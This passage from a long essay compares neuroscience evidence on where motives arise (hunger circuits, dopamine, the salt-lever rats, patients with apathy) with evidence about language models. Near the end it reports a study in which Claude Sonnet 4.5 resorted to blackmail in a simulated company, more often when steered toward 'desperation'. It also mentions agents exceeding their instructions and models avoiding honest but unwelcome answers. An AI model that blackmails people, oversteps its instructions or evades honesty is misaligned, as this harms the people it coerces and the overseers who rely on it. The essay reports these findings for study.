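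So the mice seem to have kept some of their enjoyment of food while losing the impulse to go and get it. Berridge and Robinson (1998) had already drawn that distinction in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, based on a literature review and a new study of dopamine-depleted animals. They think dopamine gives rewards their pull, which they call *incentive salience* or "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered wish. They concluded that dopamine isn't responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning what predicts it. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they argue that the pleasure comes from a smaller and more fragile set of circuits that don't depend on dopamine.

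Their view of learning conflicts with the standard account, in which dopamine is mainly a teaching signal. The starving mice don't settle that dispute, because dopamine also helps animals move. A mouse without it may be unable to start any action, whether or not it wants food.

The mice also make it harder to assign hunger to one part of the brain. The cells that make dopamine are in the upper brainstem, but much of their effect on feeding depends on the striatum, which Byrnes counts among the parts that learn. Researchers in Palmiter's group later got such mice to feed by restoring dopamine there. If a team copied every neuron in the cook's brain but left out dopamine, the copy might recognise soup, and even enjoy it, but never pick up the spoon.

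### The salt lever

If wants come from learning alone, an animal should need new experience before it starts to want something it has always hated. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this prediction on 12 female rats. This is the Dead Sea salt experiment that Byrnes cites.

Each rat had a tube that squirted liquid into its mouth, because rats won't usually drink water as salty as the experiment used. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, the rat got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

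After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with drugs that left them short of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty of salt. These rats had therefore had no chance to learn that salt tastes good when they lack sodium.

The next day the salt lever slid out, but no salt followed. The rats went straight to the lever. They grasped, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. A few days later, when their sodium had recovered, they lost interest in the salt lever again.

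The learning rule from the dumpling example can't produce this. Suppose the lever starts with a value of −3, salt is now worth +2, and the learning rate is again 0.5. One pleasant squirt raises the lever's value to −0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. Without a squirt, the value stays at −3, so the rats should have kept avoiding the lever.

Robinson and Berridge use a model that adds the animal's present state. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

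pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

where *r* here stands for what the animal learned about the cue in the past, κ (kappa) represents the state of its body and brain at this moment, and γV(next) is the discounted value of whatever comes later. If the state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the old value stands. Suppose nothing comes later and *r* is −3. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5, and the pull becomes +2. The rat hasn't learned anything new.

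But κ can't be a general increase in wanting, because the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. That lever had a value near 0, so a general increase should have made it attractive too. Something must connect a shortage of sodium with saltiness in particular. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever that predicted salt triggered a memory of the taste, and that the brain immediately gave this memory a new value. The rats could learn that the lever meant salt, but they couldn't have learned that salt was worth having, so the connection between sodium shortage and saltiness must have been innate.

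The experiment gives weaker evidence about where the new want arose. In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after strong activity. Seeing the lever while short of salt raised Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, and also in the dopamine region of the midbrain and part of the prefrontal cortex. The shortage alone raised Fos less and in fewer regions. But Fos only marks activity, and an active region may be passing on a want that began elsewhere.

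Dopamine neurons respond to what the body needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. When rats were short of sodium, salt raised that activity higher than sugar had. The same taste could therefore discourage or encourage whatever the rat had just done.

In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, salt-starved rats often failed to perform a learned action to get salt until they had tasted it while starved of it. The new want for salt seems to have attached to a cue right in front of the animal and to have had less influence on plans. People plan a great deal, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to them.

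### Counting kinds of neuron

Chen and Macosko argue for a similar division from a census of brain cells. Biologists can now sort neurons into types by measuring which genes are active in each one. Before they could do this, many expected the greatest variety in the cortex, because it does the most sophisticated work. The researcher Richard Masland guessed that the cortex might contain 1,000 types.

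Atlases of the whole mouse brain have since identified thousands of types, and most of the variety is deep beneath the cortex, especially in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons but consist largely of the same few types, repeated with small variations. Chen and Macosko explain the difference like this:

1. A region that learns can use the same general-purpose circuit for faces, music or sums, so evolution can enlarge it by making more copies of the circuit.
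2. Innate drives and reflexes can't share a circuit in this way. Thirst and nausea, for example, need different inputs, produce different outputs and last for different lengths of time.
3. Evolution therefore has to build each one separately, with its own specialised types of cell.
4. If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, they should have many types of neuron for their size, and the learning regions should have few.

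They express this as a power law, T = cN^b, where *T* is the number of types and *N* is the number of neurons. The exponent *b* is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For example, if *b* were 0.2 in one region and 1.2 in another, twice as many neurons would go with about 15% more types in the first and about 130% more in the second.

This is what we'd expect if evolution built drives one at a time, but other explanations also fit. Chen and Macosko's own example of a complicated innate circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing but isn't a desire to swallow. The brainstem runs hundreds of such routines, and counting cell types can't distinguish them from drives. A short list of cell types also doesn't prove that the cortex starts out blank, because evolution could have stored preferences in how the cells connect.

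The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, because its authors thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

Experiments on particular cells are more persuasive than the count. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies that link separate groups of neurons to thirst, itch, nausea, the need for air and the experience of isolation. Asterisk describes circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated mouse seek company and others that help control mating. The article is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory but calls it "far from validated in its details", which seems right, because finding a loneliness circuit in a mouse doesn't establish how a person comes to want a colleague's respect.

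### Fear without an amygdala

An American woman known as S.M. lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and had her watch frightening films. She showed curiosity but almost no fear, and had to be stopped from touching the more dangerous snakes.

In a 2013 study, Feinstein's team asked her to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. She panicked, as did two other patients with the same damage, while only three of twelve healthy participants did. The patients could still fear suffocation, although they showed fewer signs of dread beforehand than the healthy participants who panicked.

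Three patients are too few to show much about people in general, but they are enough to refute the claim that fear requires an amygdala. Their results fit Byrnes's view that the amygdala is one of the learning parts of the brain. It seems to help people learn and recognise external dangers, while other circuits respond to threats from inside the body. Leaving out "the emotional regions" therefore might not make a machine fearless. If a team deletes the cook's amygdala but keeps her brainstem and simulated lungs, she may walk calmly past a burning chip pan and then panic when the smoke reaches her.

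### Whether emotions have circuits of their own

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees with researchers like Panksepp and thinks the brain has no innate circuit for fear or anger. In her theory of constructed emotion, set out in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and receives signals about the body's condition, which we experience as feeling pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up. It then uses concepts learned from other people to make sense of these feelings. A racing heart may be felt as fear in a dark street, excitement at a concert or anger in a traffic jam.

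Barrett points out that instances of the same emotion vary a great deal. A frightened person may run, freeze, attack or make a joke. She also co-wrote a large review of brain-imaging studies (Lindquist et al., 2012), which found no region that was active consistently and exclusively in one emotion. Valenstein's rats also fit her theory, since the same current made them eat or drink depending on what was in the cage.

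Panksepp answers that brain imaging provides only correlations, whereas researchers who stimulate or cut part of the brain can see what effect that has. He is right that this is a stronger method. Imaging may also miss small, closely packed groups of neurons in the brainstem. Barrett can reply that the electrode produces fleeing or biting, and that calling this behavior FEAR or RAGE adds an interpretation the experiment hasn't tested.

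The disagreement has little effect on the evidence about hunger. Barrett accepts that animals have innate machinery for regulating their bodies, and activating 800 AgRP neurons makes a mouse eat, whatever we call the resulting state. The disagreement matters much more for the motives people hope to put into a safe machine. If compassion is a concept that people learn and apply to many bodily feelings, engineers won't find a compassion circuit to copy. They would have to reproduce the body, the basic pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and a culture that teaches the concept. Panksepp's CARE system would give them something more specific to look for, but even he regards it as a foundation for later learning and thought.

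### The old brain and the new

In their 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen criticize the division between an old brain and a new one on different grounds. Like Byrnes, they reject the idea that evolution built the brain in layers. They argue that the same basic regions changed together in each line of descent.

The criticism of the layered model affects both Hawkins, who still uses the terms "old brain" and "new brain", and Panksepp, whose theory was largely in line with the model, according to *Cross-Cultural Affective Neuroscience*. But Panksepp's finding that rats still play without a cortex doesn't depend on which part of the brain evolved first. The criticism does more to weaken the common assumption that a region must be motivational because it is old, or free of motives because it is recent.

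Chen and Macosko try to avoid this problem by dividing the brain according to how its parts compute. Both of their subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies have a structure for learning. They also place compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem, so their division does not separate animal urges from higher motives.

Their distinction is still unclear in places, because the steering regions also change during life, for example at puberty, or when an animal gains fat or rises in rank. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, don't count such changes as the kind of learning the cortex does. That may be fair, but a copy of the hypothalamus still has to include its current settings as well as its wiring. An emulation with a teenager's settings and a forty-year-old's memories could have unexpected motivations.

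### Drives, learned desires and considered values

The evidence that wants originate beneath the cortex is strongest for drives. Activating a few hundred cells in the hypothalamus makes a mouse hungry, rats without a cortex are still eager to play, and people without an amygdala still panic when they can't breathe. A copied brain that omitted the hypothalamus and brainstem would almost certainly lose the hunger and thirst that depend on them. Even with both regions, it could fail to act on those drives if it lacked dopamine or a working striatum.

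Learned desires depend on both sides of the division. In one experiment in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers put well-fed mice in a particular place for half-hour sessions. They used light to activate the mice's AgRP neurons for 20 minutes of each session, then switched it off while the mice were still there. Later, with no stimulation and no need for food, these mice ate more when they were back in that place, while mice whose neurons didn't respond to the light did not.

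In another group, artificial activation made the mice eat more during training, but the hunger signal didn't have the timed fall in the middle of the session, and these mice didn't acquire the habit. So a drop in the hunger signal seems to have taught the other mice to eat in that place even when they weren't hungry. This is direct evidence that an innate drive can create a desire that outlasts the need. It makes it more plausible that the reduced copy of the cook would still want to cook, at least for a while, although wanting to pursue a career is very different from wanting to eat in a certain box.

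Learning can also shape the reward. Asterisk describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The urge to copy may be innate, but the bird has to learn the standard its brain uses to reward its singing. A copy of only the innate circuits would want to sing but would lack the remembered song.

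Animal experiments reveal little about considered values, because nobody knows how to test whether a rat endorses its wish to play. The most relevant human evidence comes from Anderson and colleagues (1999), who studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy. One was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings developed normally.

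Both patients had normal intelligence on standard tests, but they lied and stole, showed little guilt, and did not change their behaviour when punished. They reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of how to avoid punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what they ought to do, which these two patients apparently never learned.

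Two cases can't rule out some other effect of the injuries, and not everyone with early prefrontal damage turns out this way. Still, these patients had a hypothalamus, a brainstem and a caring family, and that was not enough. Considered values seem to need both innate drives, which give a person something to care about, and a cortex that can learn from the consequences. If engineers reproduced every human drive correctly but got the prefrontal cortex wrong, they might raise a machine patiently and find that it understood punishment only as something to avoid.

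## Whether intelligence can do without reward and emotion

Hawkins and Hole want an intelligent machine that has no goals. For their plan to work, a mind without the brain's emotional regions has to be capable and remain without goals while people use it. It could easily have no goals but be useless, or become useful by acquiring goals. Nobody has built an artificial neocortex good enough to test, so the best evidence comes from people with brain damage and from language models, which were not copied from a brain and have no emotional regions.

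### Elliot and the card game

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had a family and a good job until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, along with the tissue it had damaged in his frontal lobes. Afterwards, Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost the job, lost his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. He talked about all this calmly. When psychologists gave him imaginary social problems, he came up with many sensible solutions, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

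Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. He thinks that when we consider an option, the body reacts as it did to similar outcomes in the past, or the brain simulates that reaction. The reaction marks the option as good or bad. Elliot could list his options, but on this account he lacked the reactions that would have marked them.

Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks and try to finish with as much play money as possible. Every card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from a $100 deck typically win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250. The experimenters don't tell the players how much each deck wins or loses.

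Healthy players usually learn to favour the $50 decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's keep drawing from the $100 decks, even though some can say these decks are bad. Healthy players also start to sweat slightly more before drawing from one, and the patients don't. In 1997, Damasio's group reported that healthy players favoured the better decks before they knew why, and concluded that bodily reactions had guided them.

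Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck and estimated its wins and losses. Those who were choosing well nearly always knew enough about the decks to justify their choices. The students identified the better decks more reliably in their answers than in their draws.

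Maia and McClelland also offer another explanation for the patients' results, that they had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. One of the $100 decks gives nine wins in a row before its first loss, which is $1,250, so someone who has learned to like that deck then has to switch. Other experiments had found that patients with this kind of damage learn a simple rule normally but keep following it after it reverses, even when they can say that it has reversed. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the $100 decks no longer started well, the patients played about as well as healthy people. That is hard to explain if they lacked the feelings needed to play the game, so trouble with switching seems more likely.

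The sweating is ambiguous too. In the original game, the bad decks also have the bigger swings between winning and losing. When Tomb and colleagues gave the bigger swings to the good decks, players sweated more before drawing from those decks but still drew from them.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that Maia and McClelland tested only healthy people and didn't measure sweating. Both points are true, but neither explains the rearranged decks. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 overview of the dispute, mentions another defence, that critics wrongly assume the markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. On this reading, a student might know that a deck is bad and still need a feeling to act on that knowledge. This version of the hypothesis is harder to refute, mainly because it predicts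 less.

The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the idea that the brain needs feedback from the body to evaluate outcomes. The brain has to evaluate an outcome before the body can react to it, so sensing that reaction seems unnecessary. If that is right, an artificial mind could do without bodily reactions, but it would still need a way to evaluate outcomes. Maia and McClelland's students had to prefer winning money to losing it in order to play well, though they didn't need sweaty hands.

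Elliot's case suggests that a machine could do very well on tests and be unable to run a restaurant. But Elliot still had goals, even if he pursued them badly.

### People who wait to be asked

Damage deeper in the brain can leave people with hardly any goals. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. They had few problems with movement and normal intellectual abilities, but they did almost nothing on their own initiative. The problem temporarily went away when somebody stimulated them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that such patients typically say their mind is empty when nobody is prompting them.

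*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became apathetic after two small strokes in an output region of the basal ganglia. His IQ was normal and he wasn't depressed. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

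In one test, a light turned from red to amber to green. KD could win money by looking at a target as soon as possible after the green, but he paid a 10p fine if he looked too early. Eyes take about a fifth of a second to react, so to win the larger prizes he had to guess when the green was coming and commit to moving before he saw it. Healthy volunteers made these anticipatory movements on 42% of trials, and made more of them as the session went on. KD made them on 8% of trials and showed no sign of learning. In another test, healthy people looked slightly faster towards whichever side offered money, and KD didn't.

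KD tried the traffic lights again an hour after a single dose of L-DOPA, the drug that got the dopamine-deficient mice eating. This time his early movements rose from 14% to 43% over the session. Practice probably doesn't explain the change, since six volunteers who repeated the test without the drug performed much as before. KD became more motivated and sociable with longer treatment, especially on a different dopamine drug.

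Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, asked patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handle. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, a harder squeeze won them a larger share of a varying sum of money. The patients could adjust their grip when told to, but they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Their skin still reacted to the larger sums, so they seem to have registered the money without being motivated by it.

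This seems to count against Hole's view that goals depend on emotions. Schmidt and colleagues note that these patients can react appropriately to good or bad news before returning to neutral, so they still have some emotion, but it doesn't lead to much action. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) treats motivation as a separate function that connects emotion to action through the basal ganglia. If he is right, engineers who leave out the emotional regions may be leaving out the wrong parts.

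Patients like KD are the closest human case to the intelligent tool that Hawkins and Hole have in mind. They can reason when asked a question but pursue almost nothing between questions, so nobody would worry about them plotting to take control.

The comparison is imperfect. KD acquired his intelligence before his strokes, over four decades in which he wanted things, whereas the tool's cortex would start out blank. He also still had his hypothalamus and brainstem. And people who answer a question when asked presumably still have some wish to oblige, which the tool's builders would have to supply.

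A person who does nothing may still have goals. According to the review *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some people who struggle to start activities after brain damage talk about their plans and know what they want to do. Conversely, two of Laplane's three patients performed repetitive actions that resembled compulsions, which suggests that a mind with little motivation can still keep doing something.

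Some patients report losing their thoughts as well as their initiative. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows LD, a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose basal ganglia were injured when his heart stopped after a heroin overdose. He reported complete mental emptiness, and L-DOPA didn't help. Three years later, he was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again, but he still had trouble planning anything complicated. His recovery supports the idea that drive and reasoning depend on partly separate circuits. However, LD would not have made a useful intelligent tool while his drive was missing.

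### Learning which thoughts are worth having

Byrnes doubts that a cortex without any reward could become very competent. A system that learns only by prediction keeps the ideas that predict well and drops the ones that don't. This works for ideas about the world, because "the oven is still hot" can turn out to be false. But if having the idea "I will move my arm" is what moves the arm, the prediction always comes true, and its accuracy gives the system no basis for choosing between moving the arm and keeping it still.

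Byrnes thinks the same problem arises with thoughts. Suppose the cook has to plan a wedding dinner for 200. She could work backwards from the time the food has to be on the tables, or she could go through her recipes in alphabetical order. Either way, if she correctly predicts how she will think, her prediction error is zero. Now suppose working backwards produces a usable plan seven times out of ten, and going alphabetically produces one only once in ten. If each usable plan earns a reward of 1, the learned value of the first method will settle at around 0.7 and that of the second at around 0.1. She can then learn which method to use, which she couldn't do from prediction error alone.

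He accepts that a system can answer some questions without reward, because the answer just comes to mind. To solve harder problems, it has to learn when to break a question into parts, when to brainstorm and when to give up on a dead end. He doesn't regard the argument as conclusive and wouldn't want to stop people from looking for a way around it.

The system might get around this by learning, as a fact about the world, that working backwards usually leads to a usable plan. A person could then ask it to think as successful planners do, so the preference for usable plans would come from the person. This may work well for problems that people already know how to solve, but for new problems, something has to try different lines of thought and judge how well each one works.

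The reward in this argument is only a score, which a machine could have without hunger, fear or affection. The argument therefore supports Damasio's view less than it first appears to, but it still counts against the idea of a capable learner with no goal at all.

### What prediction gives a language model, and what reward adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program calculates an error from the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

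error = −log p

If the text reads "the soup needs more salt" and the model gave "salt" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.11. Training changes the model's internal settings to reduce this error over an enormous amount of text. To predict what a cook will write next, it helps to represent something about soup, cooks and what cooks want, but the error doesn't depend on whether anybody gets fed.

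Imitating human text gives a language model a great deal of knowledge and lets it write like many different people. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to this imitation. In his view, these abilities don't refute the argument that thinking needs reward, because the people who wrote the text had brains that rewarded some of their thoughts over others. A model that imitates their reasoning benefits from that selection without repeating it. He thinks imitation helps explain why models often follow instructions sensibly, but also limits how far they can go beyond what people have worked out. If so, the limit should matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

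In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores them. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

r − r̄

where *r* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average reward for the group. If one attempt out of four is correct and earns 1, the average is 0.25. Training pushes up the probability of the correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and pushes down the others with a weight of 0.25 each. Any reasoning that the model wrote on the way to the answer gets the same push, so this is a way of rewarding thoughts.

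In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without giving it worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year, Yue and colleagues found that models without this training often solved as many problems as models with it, or more, given enough attempts. In these cases, reward seems to have mostly selected among lines of thought that the model could already produce, which is what Byrnes says reward has to do.

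Developers usually fix the model's weights after training, and the model can then work through a long problem without receiving any reward. This supports Hawkins's view, since it shows that a system can reason without an active drive. But past rewards still affect which thoughts come up, just as the mice in the feeding experiment kept eating in a certain place after their hunger signal had stopped.

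### Emotions without an emotional region

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have reported something like emotions in one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes and disputes the findings. The Anthropic team identified 171 patterns of internal activity in the model that represent emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. In a simulated company, the model normally resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. When the team directly strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72%. When they did the reverse, it fell to zero.

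The team calls these patterns "functional emotions" and doesn't claim that Claude feels them. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this goes too far. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body gets ready to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the patterns in Claude affect what the model writes next just as anything else in the conversation does. They also point out that studies of human brains haven't found a consistent signature for each emotion, so finding one in Claude suggests the team has located the *concept* of fear rather than fear itself.

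The point about signatures is weaker because it relies on the brain-imaging studies that Panksepp thought were the wrong kind of evidence. The point about attention and speed is better, but Goldenberg and Gross base much of it on how the network is built, and a model writing a long answer also reads what it has already written. A sentence expressing desperation near the beginning could therefore affect everything after it. Researchers could test for lasting changes of this kind, and Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model had emotions if it showed such changes.

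*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. People's writing already contains connections between fear, anger and shame, so a model that learns to predict the writing will learn the connections. Turning up "desperate" then makes the model write what a desperate character would do, whether or not the model is in any such state. To show that the emotion belongs to the system, researchers would need to find a state that changes with the system's own history and circumstances. The copied cook's hunger is such a state, because it rises when her blood sugar falls. A language model might have a comparable state if something in it rose whenever its own attempts failed, whatever the text was about.

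The blackmail results are no less worrying if the model makes threats because it is writing the part of a desperate character, since it still threatens someone.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Language models also have preferences, at least in the sense that they consistently choose some things over others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them do the one they chose. Some earlier studies had only asked models which outcome they preferred. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

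The researchers also let the models write on any topic, then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, because the goals of training don't obviously explain them. That may be right about tedium, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work. The leisure result seems less surprising, because a model that tends to write about a subject unprompted may also tend to choose questions that lead to it, and this needn't involve anything like wanting a rest.

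Researchers disagree about how consistent such preferences are. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were less likely to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied the choices systematically and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models. Incoherence didn't decline with capability, although models that had time to reason were more coherent. The two studies used different choices and tests, so both could be right, and a model might rank ordinary tasks consistently while having inconsistent values.

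Even a consistent preference may have little influence on anything except the choice itself. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The resulting rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the pieces without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

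| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the first |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked prize rather than a low-ranked one | 51% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort rather than none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer rather than "skilled" writer | 61% |
| A harmful prize rather than no prize | 41% |

The preferred prizes made no reliable difference, since 51% is about what chance would produce. The models could do better work, and did when the prompt told them to try hard. The prize could also affect their work, which was worse when the prize was harmful.

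Schmidt's patients behaved very similarly with the handle, adjusting their effort when told to but not when the reward changed. The causes are probably different, because the patients had lost a connection that most people have and the models may never have had. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test any people, and a professional translator might work no harder for a donation to her favourite country than to another, especially if she doubted that the sponsor existed. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

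However, a model can pursue a goal without preferences of this kind. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, but a simple program can keep prompting it to take the next step. This would be like having a flatmate constantly ask KD what he was going to do next. The assigned task then provides the goal and any instrumental goals that help achieve it. Developers have reported agents that went well beyond their instructions while trying to complete a task.

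### Acting like a person for other reasons

Some researchers have trained models to behave as people do. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In most of these experiments, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models did. It could also predict behaviour in some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

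Centaur might therefore predict quite accurately which deck a player in the Iowa gambling task will draw from next, but doing so doesn't require it to feel anything about losing $1,250. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has objected that Centaur can recall as many as 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven. This suggests that the process behind Centaur's answers doesn't have the limits of human memory, even when those answers match people's.

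Human-like causes can also produce behaviour that is not human-like. KD behaved very differently from most people, although nearly all of his brain was intact and one drug brought much of his old behaviour back.

An AI harms people through what it does, but testers can observe only the situations they think of creating. What the system does in other situations depends on the causes of its behaviour, so safety depends on those causes too. In the blackmail experiment, for example, testers who saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with its "calm" pattern turned up would have recorded no blackmail, and would have badly misjudged how the same model behaves in a "desperate" state.

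Safety depends on what causes a machine's behaviour and on whether those causes keep working in untested situations. The causes don't have to be human, but a machine's refusal to deceive people, for example, would have to hold even when deception was the easiest way to finish the job. We can often guess how a person will act in a new situation because we share most of her motives and have seen how they work in other people. If a machine acts like her for different reasons, those guesses may fail without warning.

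## How exact a copy must be for motives to survive

A copy of the cook's brain would act for her reasons only if it contained whatever produces them. Copying only her *connectome*, the map of her neurons and the synapses between them, almost certainly wouldn't be enough. The clearest evidence for this comes from fruit flies.

### A hungry fly and a full one

A fly that tastes sugar may extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. After 12 hours without food it does this more readily, as experiments in *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor* confirmed. The fly doesn't need new wiring for this. The review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes what probably happens:

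1. As the fly goes without food, a dopamine neuron called TH-VUM becomes more active. NPF, one of the small signalling proteins known as neuropeptides, probably sets this off.
2. TH-VUM has branches throughout the region where the sugar-sensing neurons end, and is the likely source of the dopamine that reaches them.
3. The sugar-sensing neurons have a receptor for dopamine. When dopamine activates it, they respond more strongly to the same amount of sugar.
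4. The stronger signal makes the fly more likely to extend its proboscis.

When researchers silenced TH-VUM, starved flies became less eager for sugar. When they made it more excitable, even well-fed flies became more eager.

Hunger may have a modest effect on the sensory neurons. *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* found only a trend in their peak responses to sugar, and a clear difference only in their total response to a strong solution. But *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* traced hunger's effect both to the sensory neurons and to two neurons at the next step, which amplify the signal.

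The same connectome therefore fits a hungry fly and a full one. A connectome also leaves out the receptor in step 3, because different receptor proteins look alike under the electron microscopes that produce most connectomes. Another technique swells the tissue and stains up to about 20 proteins. But the team has to choose the proteins in advance and can't stain more later, because scanning destroys the brain.

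Hunger also affects whether a fly acts on what it has learned. According to *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly*, certain dopamine neurons in a full fly suppress the output of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, so the fly doesn't respond to a smell it has learned to associate with food. Hunger quietens these neurons, and the learned response returns. Because dopamine makes a fly keener on sugar in one part of the brain but weakens its response to a remembered smell in another, a team couldn't imitate hunger by raising dopamine everywhere.

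Other changes are slower. *Cholecystokinin-like peptide mediates satiety by inhibiting sugar attraction* found that a gene needed for sensing sugar was less active in refed flies than in starved ones. *Dietary sugar inhibits satiation by decreasing the central processing of sweet taste* (May, Rosander and colleagues, 2020) found that a high-sugar diet weakened the response of some dopamine neurons to sweetness.

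The cook's connectome is practically the same before and after lunch. A copy made from the connectome alone would contain her forty years of learning about food, but no record of whether she had eaten.

### Signals outside the wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. If wiring were enough to predict what a nervous system does, we should be able to predict what this worm's nervous system does from its connectome.

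Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this directly. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment on the connectome and compared the results.

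Neuron pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the simulation predicted the size of the response less accurately than guessing the average every time would have. Many directly connected neurons didn't reliably affect each other, and some pairs that should barely have interacted did so strongly.

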